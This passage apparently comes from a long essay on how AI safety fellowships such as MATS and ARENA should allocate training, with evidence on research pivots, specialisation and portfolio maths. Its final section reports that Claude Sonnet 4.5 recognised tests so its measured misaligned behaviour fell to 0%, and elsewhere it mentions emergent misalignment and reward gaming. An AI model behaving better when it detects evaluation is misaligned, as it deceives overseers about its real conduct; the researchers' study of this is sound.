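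Scientists seem to know that changing direction has disadvantages. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied how researchers responded when the US National Institutes of Health set money aside for particular topics. Researchers could compete for this money or propose projects of their own. Myers compared the text of each call for proposals with the researchers' earlier publications, then estimated how much extra funding would make up for a less familiar topic.

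Myers estimated that getting a scientist to shift their research by one standard deviation in similarity takes a fourfold increase in expected grant funding. An earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year. The shift is small. For a scientist who had just tested a Zika vaccine on rhesus monkeys, Myers's examples of possible next projects include a dengue vaccine trial on the same species and a DNA vaccine against a monkey immunodeficiency virus.

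A topic among the 1% most similar to a scientist's past work had roughly 100 times as much effect on their decision to apply as a topic at the 80th percentile of similarity, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020).

Some of these obstacles to switching hardly apply to AI safety trainees. Myers notes that a single piece of biomedical equipment often costs more than $100,000. A trainee who changes agenda can usually keep the same laptop and rent the same chips. Trainees also have less specialised knowledge to leave behind. But scientists' preferences and social ties matter too, and these can form early. A fellow who has spent six months becoming known for one line of work may be reluctant to leave it, even for three weeks.

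Myers also found that the scientists who pursued targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the cost of redirecting them. A programme could likewise offer rotations to fellows who want one instead of requiring everyone to move.

### Specialists gain when a field speeds up

In *Creativity at the Knowledge Frontier*, Teodoridis, Bikard and Vakili found that breadth was a disadvantage for mathematicians when their field changed quickly. Soviet mathematicians had made great advances that researchers elsewhere knew little about. This work suddenly became available after the Soviet Union's collapse, which the study dates to 1989, and it transformed some subfields much more than others.

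The study followed 6,358 mathematicians outside the Soviet Union from 1980 to 2000. Specialists had published in only one of 33 subfields before the Soviet Union collapsed, while generalists were in the top tenth for breadth. Teodoridis and colleagues counted each mathematician's publications, giving more weight to those cited more often.

In the subfields that changed slowly, specialists' output fell by about 22% relative to generalists'. Their relative position was about 83% better in the fast-changing subfields, so they gained about 43% on generalists in the same subfields (0.78 × 1.83 ≈ 1.43). Specialists also became more popular as collaborators in the fast-changing subfields. The results held in Japan, which had no documented immigration of Soviet mathematicians, so competition for jobs probably doesn't explain them.

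Teodoridis and colleagues think specialists could absorb new results sooner and see which gaps those results filled, while generalists struggled to keep up with several subfields at once. AI safety in 2026 resembles the fast-changing subfields, with new models and techniques arriving every few months. This is evidence against turning trainees into generalists while the present paradigm lasts.

The Soviet case is weaker evidence about a paradigm change, because the Soviet results added to what specialists knew without overturning it. Teodoridis and colleagues warn that in a scientific revolution, such as the move from Newton's physics to Einstein's, specialists' habits and problem-solving skills may no longer give them an advantage. Old habits may even hold them back, as happened to participants in the water-jar experiments.

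A little rotation would not turn a trainee into a generalist either. The study measured breadth as 1 minus the square root of the sum of the squared shares of a person's papers in each subfield. Someone who divides their papers equally between two subfields scores 0.29, which is about where the study's generalists began. If we count weeks of work instead of papers, a fellow who spends 42 weeks on one agenda and three weeks on each of two others scores only 0.12. Four equal placements would give a score of 0.5, close to the highest in the sample. The mathematicians' experience is therefore strong evidence against dividing a fellowship into equal parts, but little evidence about the effect of spending a few weeks away from a main agenda.

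### Whether an early pivot costs less

Trainees have less to lose than established researchers, so an early change of direction ought to be cheaper. The data don't clearly support this.

Hill and colleagues estimated the pivot penalty at different career stages by comparing papers by the same person. Moving from a pivot size of 0 to 1 lowered the hit rate by 5.0 percentage points in the first three years after a researcher's first publication, by 3.7 points in years four to nine, and by 3.1 points from year ten. These estimates suggest that the penalty is larger early in a career, but they are imprecise, and a difference as large as the one between the earliest and latest groups would arise by chance about 15% of the time. An analysis of all career stages together, which didn't compare people with themselves, found instead that the penalty grew by 1.6% of its starting size with each year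 of experience.

To compare early-career researchers of similar productivity, Hill and colleagues included only those with exactly five publications in the previous three years. Few people starting a safety fellowship have published that much, and the method can't measure a pivot by someone who has published nothing.

*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) looked at an earlier stage. Xiang, David and colleagues analysed 171,347 applications for doctoral places at one large US university between 2013 and 2023, and found that 38.5% of applicants wanted to study something different from their previous degree. They measured the distance between subjects by comparing the words used in about ten million abstracts. The average pivot was about as large as a move from physics to astronomy.

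After allowing for grades, test scores and other differences, they found that an average pivot lowered the chance of admission by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of 15%. Enrolled students who had made an average pivot were 10.7% less likely to graduate at any given time. These students published about as much as the others, received about as many citations and were no more likely to be among the most successful in their year. A recommendation from someone in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the admission penalty, though in the main analysis this could have been due to chance.

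These students were not a random sample. If the university admitted only the most promising applicants who were changing subject, pivoting probably sets students back more than the figures suggest. Xiang and colleagues also warn that a trait such as a taste for novelty might make people both change subject and leave before graduating, so the results can't show that the same person would have graduated sooner without changing subject.

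The distances are also much larger than most rotations require. Someone who moves from interpretability to evaluations stays within AI research, and Xiang and colleagues would probably not count this as a pivot. The evidence suggests that a large change of direction sets back even young researchers. It is unknown whether a small one sets a trainee back by more than the weeks it takes.

### A 12-month fellowship with and without rotation

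In a hypothetical 12-month fellowship with 48 working weeks after holidays, one fellow stays on a single agenda, while another has the same main agenda but spends three weeks with each of two other teams. The second fellow needs about a week after each rotation to remember where the main project stood and get it moving again.

| Weeks | One agenda throughout | Main agenda with two rotations |
|---|---|---|
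| 1–12 | Main agenda | Main agenda, up to a first small result |
| 13–15 | Main agenda | First rotation |
| 16–30 | Main agenda | One week to restart, then 14 weeks on the main agenda |
| 31–33 | Main agenda | Second rotation |
| 34–48 | Main agenda | One week to restart, then 14 weeks to finish and write up |
| Productive weeks on the main agenda | 48 | 40 |

The two rotations take eight weeks from the main project, or a sixth of the year. If each gives its host team one week of useful work, after subtracting the time the hosts spend teaching, the net loss is six weeks.

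If the fellow then works in AI safety for three years, the rotations have to raise their productivity by just under 4% to make up for the lost 1.4 months. The required gain would be nearly 12% if the fellow worked for only one year, and a little more than 1% if they worked for ten.

Better fit could supply the 4%. If one fellow in five discovers a more suitable agenda and becomes 20% more productive there, the average gain across all fellows is 4%. That one in five should include only fellows who would not have made the discovery without rotating. Rotation also has to improve on quicker ways of testing fit, since a week of trials like the one in the megastream might identify most of the bad matches.

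New methods could supply it too. A fellow who learns to notice flawed baselines might avoid one wasted experiment in every 25, which alone would be enough.

Protection against a paradigm change is much less likely to make up for the lost work. With the break-even model's illustrative values and a three-year horizon, each month that the rotations cut from catch-up time is worth about 0.1 months of work in advance (0.26 × 0.4). To make up for 1.4 months of lost work, the rotations would have to cut about 13 months, which is longer than the whole catch-up period in most of the cases considered earlier. With a ten-year horizon, they would have to cut five and a half months. If work after the change counted triple, the three-year figure would fall to about four and a half months, which is possible only if catching up is slow.

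A programme should schedule rotations mainly because they improve present work, and treat protection against a paradigm change as a bonus. Putting both rotations at the start of the year saves time, because fellows don't have to restart their main project twice. It also helps them choose their main agenda, although beginners will contribute less to their hosts. Another option is a week of trials for everyone, followed by a single three-week rotation for fellows who have finished a first result and can name a method they want to learn. To make up for those three weeks, the rotation needs to increase a fellow's output by only about 2% over three years.

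### Signs that rotation is failing

Ten weeks is often only long enough to build momentum on a research project, so a three-week rotation suits a replication, a comparison of two methods or a well-defined part of a larger experiment. If most rotations end with half-written code that nobody on the host team uses, the tasks are too big. A programme can check this by asking hosts a month later what work they kept.

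The main project may suffer as well. If fellows regularly need two or three weeks to restart instead of one, the rotations interrupt them at the wrong time. Scheduling rotations after a fellow submits a paper or finishes an experiment may help. If rotating fellows still complete far fewer main projects than earlier cohorts did, the programme should shorten the rotations or stop them.

Rotations can overload mentors even when the number of fellows stays the same, because each arriving fellow needs an introduction to the team's code, data and unwritten habits. The summer 2026 programme at MATS has 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 introductions per mentor. If every fellow also did two rotations, the average would rise to 3.6. Early symptoms include late feedback, cancelled meetings, and hosts giving visitors routine chores because they have no time to explain anything harder. With co-supervision,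 the equivalent problem is a fellow who receives conflicting instructions and spends the week trying to satisfy both mentors.

A rotation can also run smoothly and achieve nothing. If after several rounds nobody has changed agenda, borrowed a method or dropped a bad idea, the fellows are probably visiting teams too similar to their own. If nearly everyone asks to move to the same famous team, they may be learning which team is prestigious more than which one suits them.

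## Dividing places between theoretical and empirical trainees

Rotations broaden individual fellows. A programme can also let each trainee specialise and divide its places among several research agendas, so that a change of AI paradigm would harm some trainees more than the cohort as a whole. The widest split in this portfolio of places is usually between empirical trainees, who learn mainly to run experiments on existing AI systems, and theoretical trainees, who learn mainly to use proof, formal modelling and conceptual argument.

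### Why a group should not all back the favourite

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) imagined chemists trying to find the structure of a molecule. They can take X-ray photographs or guess at the structure and build models. Each chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. But only model-building works for this molecule, so they never find the structure. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the group would have done better if a few had tried the less promising method.

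Kitcher also asked how a group might divide itself without anyone giving orders. Suppose 100 chemists each want a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. If X-rays have an 80% chance of working and models have a 20% chance, about 80 chemists would end up using X-rays and 20 using models, because each would then have a 1% chance of the prize. This assumes that a fairly small group is enough to make either method work. AI safety trainees have weaker reasons to spread out, because most jobs and mentors are in empirical work and hiring a second good evaluator doesn't halve the first one's salary. A programme that wants theorists will probably have to reserve places for them.

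Kevin Zollman, another philosopher, studied how groups abandon a good idea too early. One of his examples is the idea that bacteria cause peptic ulcers. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer published a study of biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and reported no bacteria living in the stomach. His staining method barely shows the species that causes most ulcers, but nearly everyone stopped looking because of his study. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979 with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall won the 2005 Nobel Prize in medicine for the discovery.

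In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between two methods without knowing how often each succeeds. They use whichever looks better, then learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are in touch with. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can turn the whole group against the better method, and then nobody produces the evidence to correct the mistake. Groups settled on the better method more often when scientists saw only some of each other's results, or when they started with very strong opinions. When both conditions held, they never agreed. Zollman concluded that diversity helps only while the group is still finding out what works. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many other ways of improving group decisions also work by keeping the group diverse for a time.

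A programme could follow this advice by protecting its theoretical places for several cohorts and then reviewing them. The review would be harder than in medicine, because doctors can see within weeks whether an antibiotic cures ulcers, while a theory of how AI systems form goals may not clearly succeed or fail within three years.

Specialists also may not change fields when the evidence changes. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) found that highly specialised physicists tended to stay in their area, and that scientists moved towards areas where they already had collaborators. This is only an association, but it suggests a simple addition to any portfolio. Theoretical and empirical trainees could share an office and an occasional project, so that each knows people on the other side.

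### How many places to give each group

Suppose a programme has 100 places. Its organisers think there is an 80% chance that empirical training will turn out to matter and a 20% chance that theoretical training will. For now, assume that only one of the two can matter and that trainees in the other contribute nothing.

If each extra trainee in a field added as much as the last, the programme should train no theorists, because an empirical place would always have an expected value of 0.8 and a theoretical place 0.2. The case for a mixed cohort depends on diminishing returns. The fiftieth person to join a line of research usually adds less than the fifth, because others have already taken the best mentors and the most promising projects.

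One simple assumption is that a group's value grows with the square root of its size, so that four times as many people do twice as much useful work. With *n* empirical and *m* theoretical places, the programme then wants to maximise:

0.8√*n* + 0.2√*m*

At the best division, the last place in each group adds the same expected value, since otherwise moving a place from one group to the other would help. Therefore 0.8/√*n* = 0.2/√*m*. Then √*n* is four times √*m*, and *n* is sixteen times *m*, which gives about 94 empirical places and 6 theoretical ones.

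If value instead grows with the logarithm of a group's size, every doubling of the group adds the same amount. The condition becomes 0.8/*n* = 0.2/*m*, which gives a division of 80 and 20.

Kitcher used another curve, *p*(1 − e^(−*kn*)), which rises quickly and then levels off near a ceiling *p*. The larger *k* is, the fewer people it takes to get close to the ceiling. For 100 places and ceilings of 0.8 and 0.2, his formula for the best division gives 50 + 0.69/*k* empirical places. The table compares the results.

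| How a group's value grows with its size | Empirical places | Theoretical places |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 100 | 0 |
| Square root | 94 | 6 |
| Towards a ceiling, half reached with 35 people | 85 | 15 |
| Logarithm | 80 | 20 |
| Towards a ceiling, half reached with 14 people | 64 | 36 |

The probabilities are the same in every row, so all the variation comes from how fast returns diminish. Designers who argue only about the chance that theory will matter may therefore be overlooking most of what they disagree about. They could get some idea of how fast returns diminish by asking mentors what a second, fourth and eighth trainee would add to their work.

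The exact division often matters less than it seems. Under square-root returns, a split of 94 empirical and 6 theoretical places is only 3% better than having no theorists, and two theoretical places would provide about four fifths of that gain. Logarithmic returns can't be used to decide whether to have any theorists, because an empty group would count as infinitely bad.

These curves don't cover methods that achieve little until a critical mass of people work on them, which Kitcher also considered. If a line of research needed 50 people to reach its full potential, his formula for such methods gives six people 4% of that potential and 20 people 35%. Six theorists scattered among six unrelated questions might achieve almost nothing. A programme with six theoretical places should probably give them to one or two mentors whose fellows can check each other's arguments.

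The calculation also treats the programme as the whole field. Suppose the field already has 500 empirical researchers and 20 theoretical ones, and the programme wants its 100 trainees to bring all 620 people to the best division. With square-root returns, it should train about 16 or 17 theorists instead of 6. With logarithmic returns, it should train only theorists. A programme therefore needs to know what others are training people for before it copies anyone's percentages.

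### When each group is useful in both cases

Trainees are usually of some use outside their speciality. If each group is 10% as useful as specialists at the other group's work, the best division under logarithmic returns moves from 80 empirical and 20 theoretical places to 87 and 13. With square-root returns, all 100 places should be empirical. If the figure is 30%, the same as the specialist's retained value in the break-even calculation, an entirely empirical cohort is best under both curves. A hundred empirical trainees could then do as much theoretical work as 30 theorists, so adding theorists would help less.

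The best split changes if theorists can also do experiments but empirical trainees can contribute nothing to theory. If theorists are half as useful as empirical trainees at experiments, then with square-root returns the best split is 78 empirical places and 22 theoretical ones. This assumption about theorists has become more plausible now that they can ask AI agents to write their experimental code.

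These sums treat ten people who can each do a tenth of a theorist's work as equal to one theorist. That is doubtful, because ten people who can't tell whether a definition is useful can't replace one who can. The two groups may also need each other, since a theorist can tell an experimenter what to measure, and can learn from a surprising result that an assumption is wrong. In that case, a mixed cohort makes sense even without uncertainty about the future.

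A small theoretical group is a fairly safe choice despite these doubts. If the 30% figure were right and returns followed the square root, six unnecessary theoretical places would lower the cohort's expected value by only about 1%.

### How MATS builds its portfolio

MATS shapes its portfolio mainly by choosing mentors, who then choose their fellows. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to be mentors and together asked for 223 fellows, but the programme expected to take 80. Twelve advisers from safety nonprofits, AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmakers rated the mentor applicants from 1 to 10. Each applicant received at least three ratings, except one who applied late.

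MATS generally accepted applicants with an average rating of 7 or more. It also accepted some with ratings between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly because it suspected its advisers had biases. The table shows the result by research track. The Agency track, which is closest to theoretical work, covers models of ideal agents and how they interact.

| Track | Applicants to mentor | Accepted mentors | Fellows |
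|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

The Agency track received 13% of the fellows, which happens to fall between the 6% and 20% in the allocation example. This is not evidence that MATS used such a formula. The track is an imperfect measure of theoretical training, because some of its research on cooperation between AI systems is experimental, and some interpretability research outside the track is theoretical.

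A simple average of expert ratings would tend to repeat the mistake of the X-ray chemists, because every place would go to the agendas most experts already favour. The diversity band between 5 and 7 guards against this, as does the extra attention MATS gave to specialists' ratings when it chose mentors for neglected areas. But specialists may overrate their own subject, and only one of the 12 advisers worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are and how they reason. Advisers also mostly rated people in their own areas, so a 7 for a theorist may not be equivalent to a 7 for an evaluator.

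One commenter objected that outsiders couldn't check the process from summary statistics about unnamed advisers. MATS later named ten of the twelve advisers. It had kept the names private so that advisers could rate applicants honestly, and said its own team and primary funders were responsible for the integrity of the process.

Funders also influence the portfolio by affecting the programme's size. Looking back on its winter 2023–24 programme, MATS said the number of fellows it could support depended partly on funders' enthusiasm for its mentors. An agenda that advisers respect but donors dislike may therefore get fewer places. Several donors with different views would protect a portfolio better than several who all take the same advice.

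In the winter 2023–24 MATS programme, 37% of fellows' talks featured mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the computations inside a network. MATS judged this too much and planned to shift places towards evaluations, oversight and control. A year later it accepted 29% of the interpretability researchers who applied to mentor, compared with 59% of applicants in the tracks it wanted to expand. However, 23% of fellows were still in interpretability, because its mentors took more fellows each.

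This made the portfolio more varied, but not necessarily more likely to survive a paradigm change, since a model like CodeBot would undermine evaluations too. The programme's selection criteria at the time came closer to addressing this problem, because they included whether an agenda could start a paradigm shift in safety research if the field needed one.

By 2026 MATS had a separate theory track for work that relies mainly on reasoning and proof. The track aims at "durable conceptual progress rather than experimental results on today's models", because larger versions of current experiments may not solve some of the hardest problems. Applicants need mathematical maturity and a willingness to work on questions that nobody has yet stated precisely. Fellows still have to produce a paper, report or formal result within ten weeks, though MATS expects many to keep refining it afterwards.

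### Training people to start new agendas

A theory track with established mentors mostly trains people for existing theoretical agendas. *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* (2022), from the AI safety company Conjecture, argued that newcomers learn their mentor's way of seeing the problem along with the mentor's methods, and later find it hard to imagine a very different approach. Conjecture counted MATS as this kind of training and described it as an accelerated PhD.

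Conjecture's alternative was Refine, a three-month incubator that ran from August to October 2022 with five participants. They spent the first two weeks on the history and philosophy of science and on ways of thinking about alignment. For the next ten weeks, they proposed ideas, had them criticised and wrote them up. Refine's founder, Adam Shimi, acted as a general mentor who could find value and faults in almost any approach. The MATS theory track expected advanced mathematics, but Conjecture did not, because it thought much good conceptual work needed only the basics.

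Refine's goal was for participants to leave with radically different agendas of their own. None of the five did, by Shimi's count in Conjecture's *What I Learned Running Refine*. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were not radically different from established approaches. One was still developing an idea, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one felt they needed more training.

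Shimi blamed the design more than the participants. He had advertised mainly in communities already interested in AI safety, so he was unlikely to find a linguist or a sociologist. Each participant was also weak in at least one trait that independent work requires, such as generating ideas or coping with its insecurity. He thought the participants should have started with a broad survey of the field and looked for flaws in existing ideas.

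Some colleagues thought he was too harsh. One expected very few new directions even from a perfect programme, and thought success would usually mean variations on existing approaches. Another preferred to ask whether established researchers thought the participants were heading towards something promising. Some leniency is justified, because if one participant in ten could be expected to start a radically new agenda, a cohort of five would produce none 59% of the time. Refine's result is therefore weak evidence that such training can't work, though it suggests that three months is too short.

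Of the five, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel later advised MATS on its choice of mentors for summer 2025, and Linda Linsefors became a mentor at the AFFINE seminar. Refine had not aimed for either outcome, and at least two participants were already deeply involved in the field before the programme, so it is hard to know how much it contributed.

Shimi also came to doubt the aim of training people to find new directions, because it left the hardest questions to the next generation. That makes sense only if there is plenty of time. Someone who expects to have only a few years and already has a promising idea may do better to pursue it than to train others.

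The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship instead seeks variety in people's backgrounds, bringing researchers from other disciplines into AI safety without requiring each to invent an agenda. Conjecture credited it with a more diverse cohort than Refine's, but said it had struggled with the fields furthest from alignment, such as the social sciences. Recruiting people who already think differently is probably easier than teaching similar people to do so, but someone still has to help the recruits find an AI safety problem that their discipline can address.

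The first AFFINE seminar, in 2026, gave thirty participants a month to think about the deepest difficulties of aligning superintelligence. It removed the pressure to produce papers, since people who have only a few months tend to work within an existing framing of the problem. Participants taught each other, using an app to list the topics they could explain. At first they kept trying to guess what the organisers secretly wanted to reward. They did this less once the organisers said they wanted ambitious theoretical thinking, not work that could be finished in a month.

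Participants gave the seminar 9.1 out of 10 when asked if they would recommend it, and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. These ratings show that they valued the month, but not that any of them will develop a new agenda, and the organisers admit that they can't measure how freely people learned to think. Unexpectedly, participants who worked in governance or communications also benefited, and reported that the seminar was much more useful to them than events designed for governance specialists. A programme could therefore offer a few weeks of theory to people who won't go on to do theoretical research.

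### Whether theory outlasts a paradigm

People often defend places for theoretical trainees by saying that a theorem stays true when AI systems change. The streams in the 2026 theory track at MATS differ in how much their work depends on the kind of AI system. One is about when a learning system with limited reasoning ability should come to trust another, which does not depend on how either system works. Another is about how an AI system could prove that its answers are correct, which would be valuable for any system able to supply such proofs.

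Other streams develop theories of present systems. One builds simplified mathematical models of how networks go wrong in training, for example by learning to earn rewards without doing the task. Another studies how networks that learn by predicting the next word represent their beliefs about the world. The Alignment Research Center's work on explaining neural networks is also of this kind. If the next paradigm kept neural networks, as Scott Alexander expects, much of this work would survive. If AI moved to the brain-like algorithm that Steven Byrnes expects, researchers might have to start again. A programme should ask what a theoretical project assumes about AI systems, just as it would for an item on a syllabus.

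Theories that don't mention neural networks usually still assume a particular kind of agent, often one with fixed goals, consistent preferences and a clear boundary between itself and the world. Today's LLMs fit this poorly. The same model can play different characters in different conversations, and a company can run thousands of copies at once, so it isn't obvious whether "the agent" is the weights, the character or the copy. CodeBot would fit even worse, because its users gradually change what it is inclined to do. Theorists know about such problems. One stream at MATS starts from the complaint that existing theories poorly describe agents that model, threaten or merge with each other.

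A theory can also remain valid without anyone using it. In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideally intelligent agent. It is as valid now as it was then, but no computer can run it exactly, and developers built LLMs without it. Formal logic, which Leike recommended to future safety researchers in 2016, is also still valid but little used in most safety training.

Some theoretical ideas have done much better. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it as a target. He was writing about monetary policy, but AI developers face the same problem when a model learns to score well on a test without doing the intended work. The idea has survived every change in AI since then, perhaps because it depends so little on how the system works.

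Theoretical training is a good hedge against a paradigm change if someone will eventually use the results, and if that happens within the working horizon. A theorist whose work keeps 90% of its value after the change is still a poor hedge if the work had almost no value to begin with. Goodhart's law easily met the first condition, but took decades to become important in AI.

### What AI's mathematical results change

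What a theoretical trainee can usefully do changed in the autumn of 2026. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) recounts that on 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted four pages announcing that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the AI model Claude. He published the formal proof the same day, as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check a proof. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) estimate that LLMs can now produce a decent new result within an hour, with little or no human help.

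AI's effect on the division depends on whether it replaces theorists or makes them more productive. Suppose AI could do as much theoretical safety work as a certain number of people. With square-root returns, there would be no case for training human theorists once that number exceeded about six. With logarithmic returns, this would happen once it reached 25. If AI instead made each theorist ten times as productive and did nothing for empirical trainees, the best division with square-root returns would be 62 empirical places and 38 theoretical ones. With logarithmic returns, the division would stay at 80 and 20, because multiplying a group's output would add the same amount whatever the group's size. If AI helped both groups equally, the division would not change with either type of returns.

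Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that AI agents at the safety start-up Resolution translated the resolution of singularities, a major theorem from the 1960s, into 600,000 lines of Lean. The work took about a week and cost an estimated $135,000. The company wanted the theorem because it underlies a theory of how neural networks generalise, and has since used the code to extend parts of that theory. A researcher chose the goal and worked with agents on a 112-page plan, and other agents did most of the rest. With AI, the theorist achieved far more than they could have alone, but the project left little for a junior mathematician to do.

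The organisers of AFFINE expect this pattern to continue. They argue that AI systems improve fastest on well-specified problems with checkable answers, and that safety research will therefore depend increasingly on people who can find the right questions. METR's finding that models did worse when success was hard to check supports their argument for now.

Borretti (2026), in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, expects AI systems to become better than people even at choosing problems, teaching results and deciding which results matter. Companies that wait for a human to understand a result would then lose to those that don't. This is a forecast without dates, but anyone planning a long theoretical education should take it seriously. If AI becomes better than people at judging problems within two years, a trainee who spends those years studying mathematics will finish too late to contribute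 that judgement.

His argument is weaker for safety than for mathematics. A computer can check that a conclusion follows from a definition of "safe", but not that the definition describes what people want. If an untrustworthy AI system chose the definition, a correct proof could give false reassurance. Someone with enough mathematics to understand what the assumptions imply has to examine them. Safety researchers are also trying to prevent a world in which AI systems make all the discoveries and no human understands them.

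Some mathematicians are rethinking their profession along similar lines. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) begins with William Thurston's remark that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. In *A beginning for mathematics*, Litt (2026) assumes that AI will soon surpass people at most or all of mathematics, but thinks human understanding can still deepen. He warns that it could stall if universities don't adapt. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026), one mathematician says that without adaptation "there's just no more math in 50 years".

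If judgement is becoming the scarce skill, programmes should select for it directly. Etingof and Gerovitch want universities to rely more on talks, discussion and oral examinations, and less on papers. The theory track at MATS asks for evidence of hard formal work, ideally in writing, and AI has made such evidence much easier to produce. A safety programme could give applicants a plausible but flawed definition of, say, honesty in an AI system, and spend an hour discussing with them what it would permit. Trainees could do the same exercise, using AI to prove what follows from each corrected definition.

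The new results may also make theorists easier to recruit. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, surveyed graduate students and postdocs because they have the most at stake personally as AI changes mathematics. Some of them may want another use for their training. They have already spent years on the mathematics that John Wentworth recommends, so a safety programme would need to add only a few months of context and supervised work. This is much faster than educating a theorist from the beginning, so AI has less time to overtake the trainee.

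A programme that estimates a 20% chance that theory will matter could start with 6 to 15 theoretical trainees in every 100, grouped under a few mentors. After each cohort, it could give an AI system the questions these trainees started with and see how much of their work the system can reproduce. If the system matches their proofs but not their choice of definitions, the programme should keep the places and spend less time teaching proof. If the system matches both, further theoretical places would be hard to justify except for people whose main job will be to check what AI systems produce.

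## Updating the syllabus and retraining alumni

A programme has to pay for extra fundamentals, rotations and theoretical places before anyone knows whether the AI paradigm will change. It can instead train people for present systems and pay to retrain them if a change comes. By the break-even calculation, this approach is better when people catch up quickly, so a programme that chooses it has to make sure they can.

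### What to have ready

The programme needs a syllabus it can update one part at a time, someone responsible for updating it, refresher courses for alumni, and money in reserve.

In a modular syllabus, each unit lists its prerequisites, so a designer can replace one unit without breaking the others. ARENA's material already works roughly like this. In AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals*, a free course that began in November 2026, participants work through only the ARENA sections that suit their goals, with an instructor nearby. People who study alone need clearer guidance. Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rated the experience 9 out of 10 but sometimes found the order of the sections confusing. Zhang is a software engineer who had last studied machine learning before GPT-2, so returning alumni would probably have similar difficulty.

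Someone also needs to be responsible for revising the syllabus, or running the next course will take priority. Neuromatch's job advertisement *Curriculum Specialist* (2026) gives an idea of the cost. It seeks two people to help build a two-week online course on collective behaviour, each working about 15 hours a week for six to nine months. At the advertised US rates of $28 to $35 an hour, their combined wages would be between $22,000 and $41,000, not counting the time of the academics who direct the course. Neuromatch wanted to fill the posts by December 2026 and launch the course in July 2027, about seven months later.

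Refresher courses have to fit around jobs. The Montréal course runs on 14 Saturdays, and people can join whenever they are ready. But according to cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), most programmes run once or twice a year with short application windows, and many of the coming winter's cohorts had closed by October. Applications for ARENA 8.0 opened 13 weeks before the course did, to leave time for a coding test and interviews. Alumni have already passed such tests and should be able to skip them. They could also try out new exercises before the next cohort gets them.

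The reserve has to be larger than it first appears. If a programme has 30 alumni who would each need 12 weeks of retraining, at $1,500 a week for living costs, retraining them would cost $540,000, plus perhaps $40,000 to write the course. With a 26% chance of a paradigm change within three years, the expected cost is about $150,000. Teaching everyone for an extra 12 weeks in advance would certainly cost the full amount, and nobody would know what to teach.

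A reserve of $150,000 would retrain only about a quarter of the alumni. All 30 would need help at once after a paradigm change, whereas a fire insurer can hold much less than the value of the houses it covers because few of them burn down in the same year. The programme must hold the full $580,000 needed to retrain everyone, or get a funder to promise it. A funder that made the same promise to several programmes would have to pay them all at once. This could affect Coefficient Giving, which supports both ARENA and MATS.

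### How ARENA revised its course in 15 weeks

Between the end of ARENA 7.0 on 6 February 2026 and the start of ARENA 8.0 on 25 May, ARENA made what it called its biggest ever expansion of the syllabus, because AI safety techniques can become obsolete within months. Callum McDougall wrote a new chapter on misaligned behaviour, called Alignment Science, with five sets of exercises. One covers emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. Another covers models that reason at length. Additions to the interpretability week included "activation oracles", which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity.

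ARENA could work this fast because the people writing its material already knew the subjects. McDougall works on interpretability at Google DeepMind. David Quarel, the head teaching assistant, wrote the new reinforcement learning material, and James Hindmarch, who led the programme, wrote the new material on AI control. ARENA also had a settled format, and its participants fill in a two-minute feedback form every day.

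The speed had drawbacks. The alignment science chapter alone contains five to ten days of work, but the course still lasted five weeks. Participants liked the new material, though ARENA reports that some exercise sets took longer than a day. Revision also depended on a few people with other duties, which may be why ARENA hoped to hire a full-time content developer in 2026.

After a paradigm change, ARENA would still have its format and feedback forms, but its authors would have to learn the subject before writing about it. Neuromatch's seven months would then be a better estimate of the time needed than ARENA's 15 weeks. Even that may be too short, since Neuromatch's course directors already know their field.

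### Interpretability as a live test

Programmes have a recent change in interpretability to respond to. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, judging progress mainly by how accurately the autoencoders reconstructed a network's activity. It came to see this as a mistake, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough or what it would make possible. The autoencoders often did poorly on practical tasks. For example, the team had expected classifiers built on them to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

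Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends choosing a task on today's models that stands in for a future safety problem, then trying the simplest methods first. Its main example comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0%, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the model's activity associated with being tested. Subtracting it raised the rate to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did not beat this technique, called steering, which trainees use in the last step of the Tromsø exercise. The direction might also have been associated with misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the 8%, but Google DeepMind considers this unlikely.

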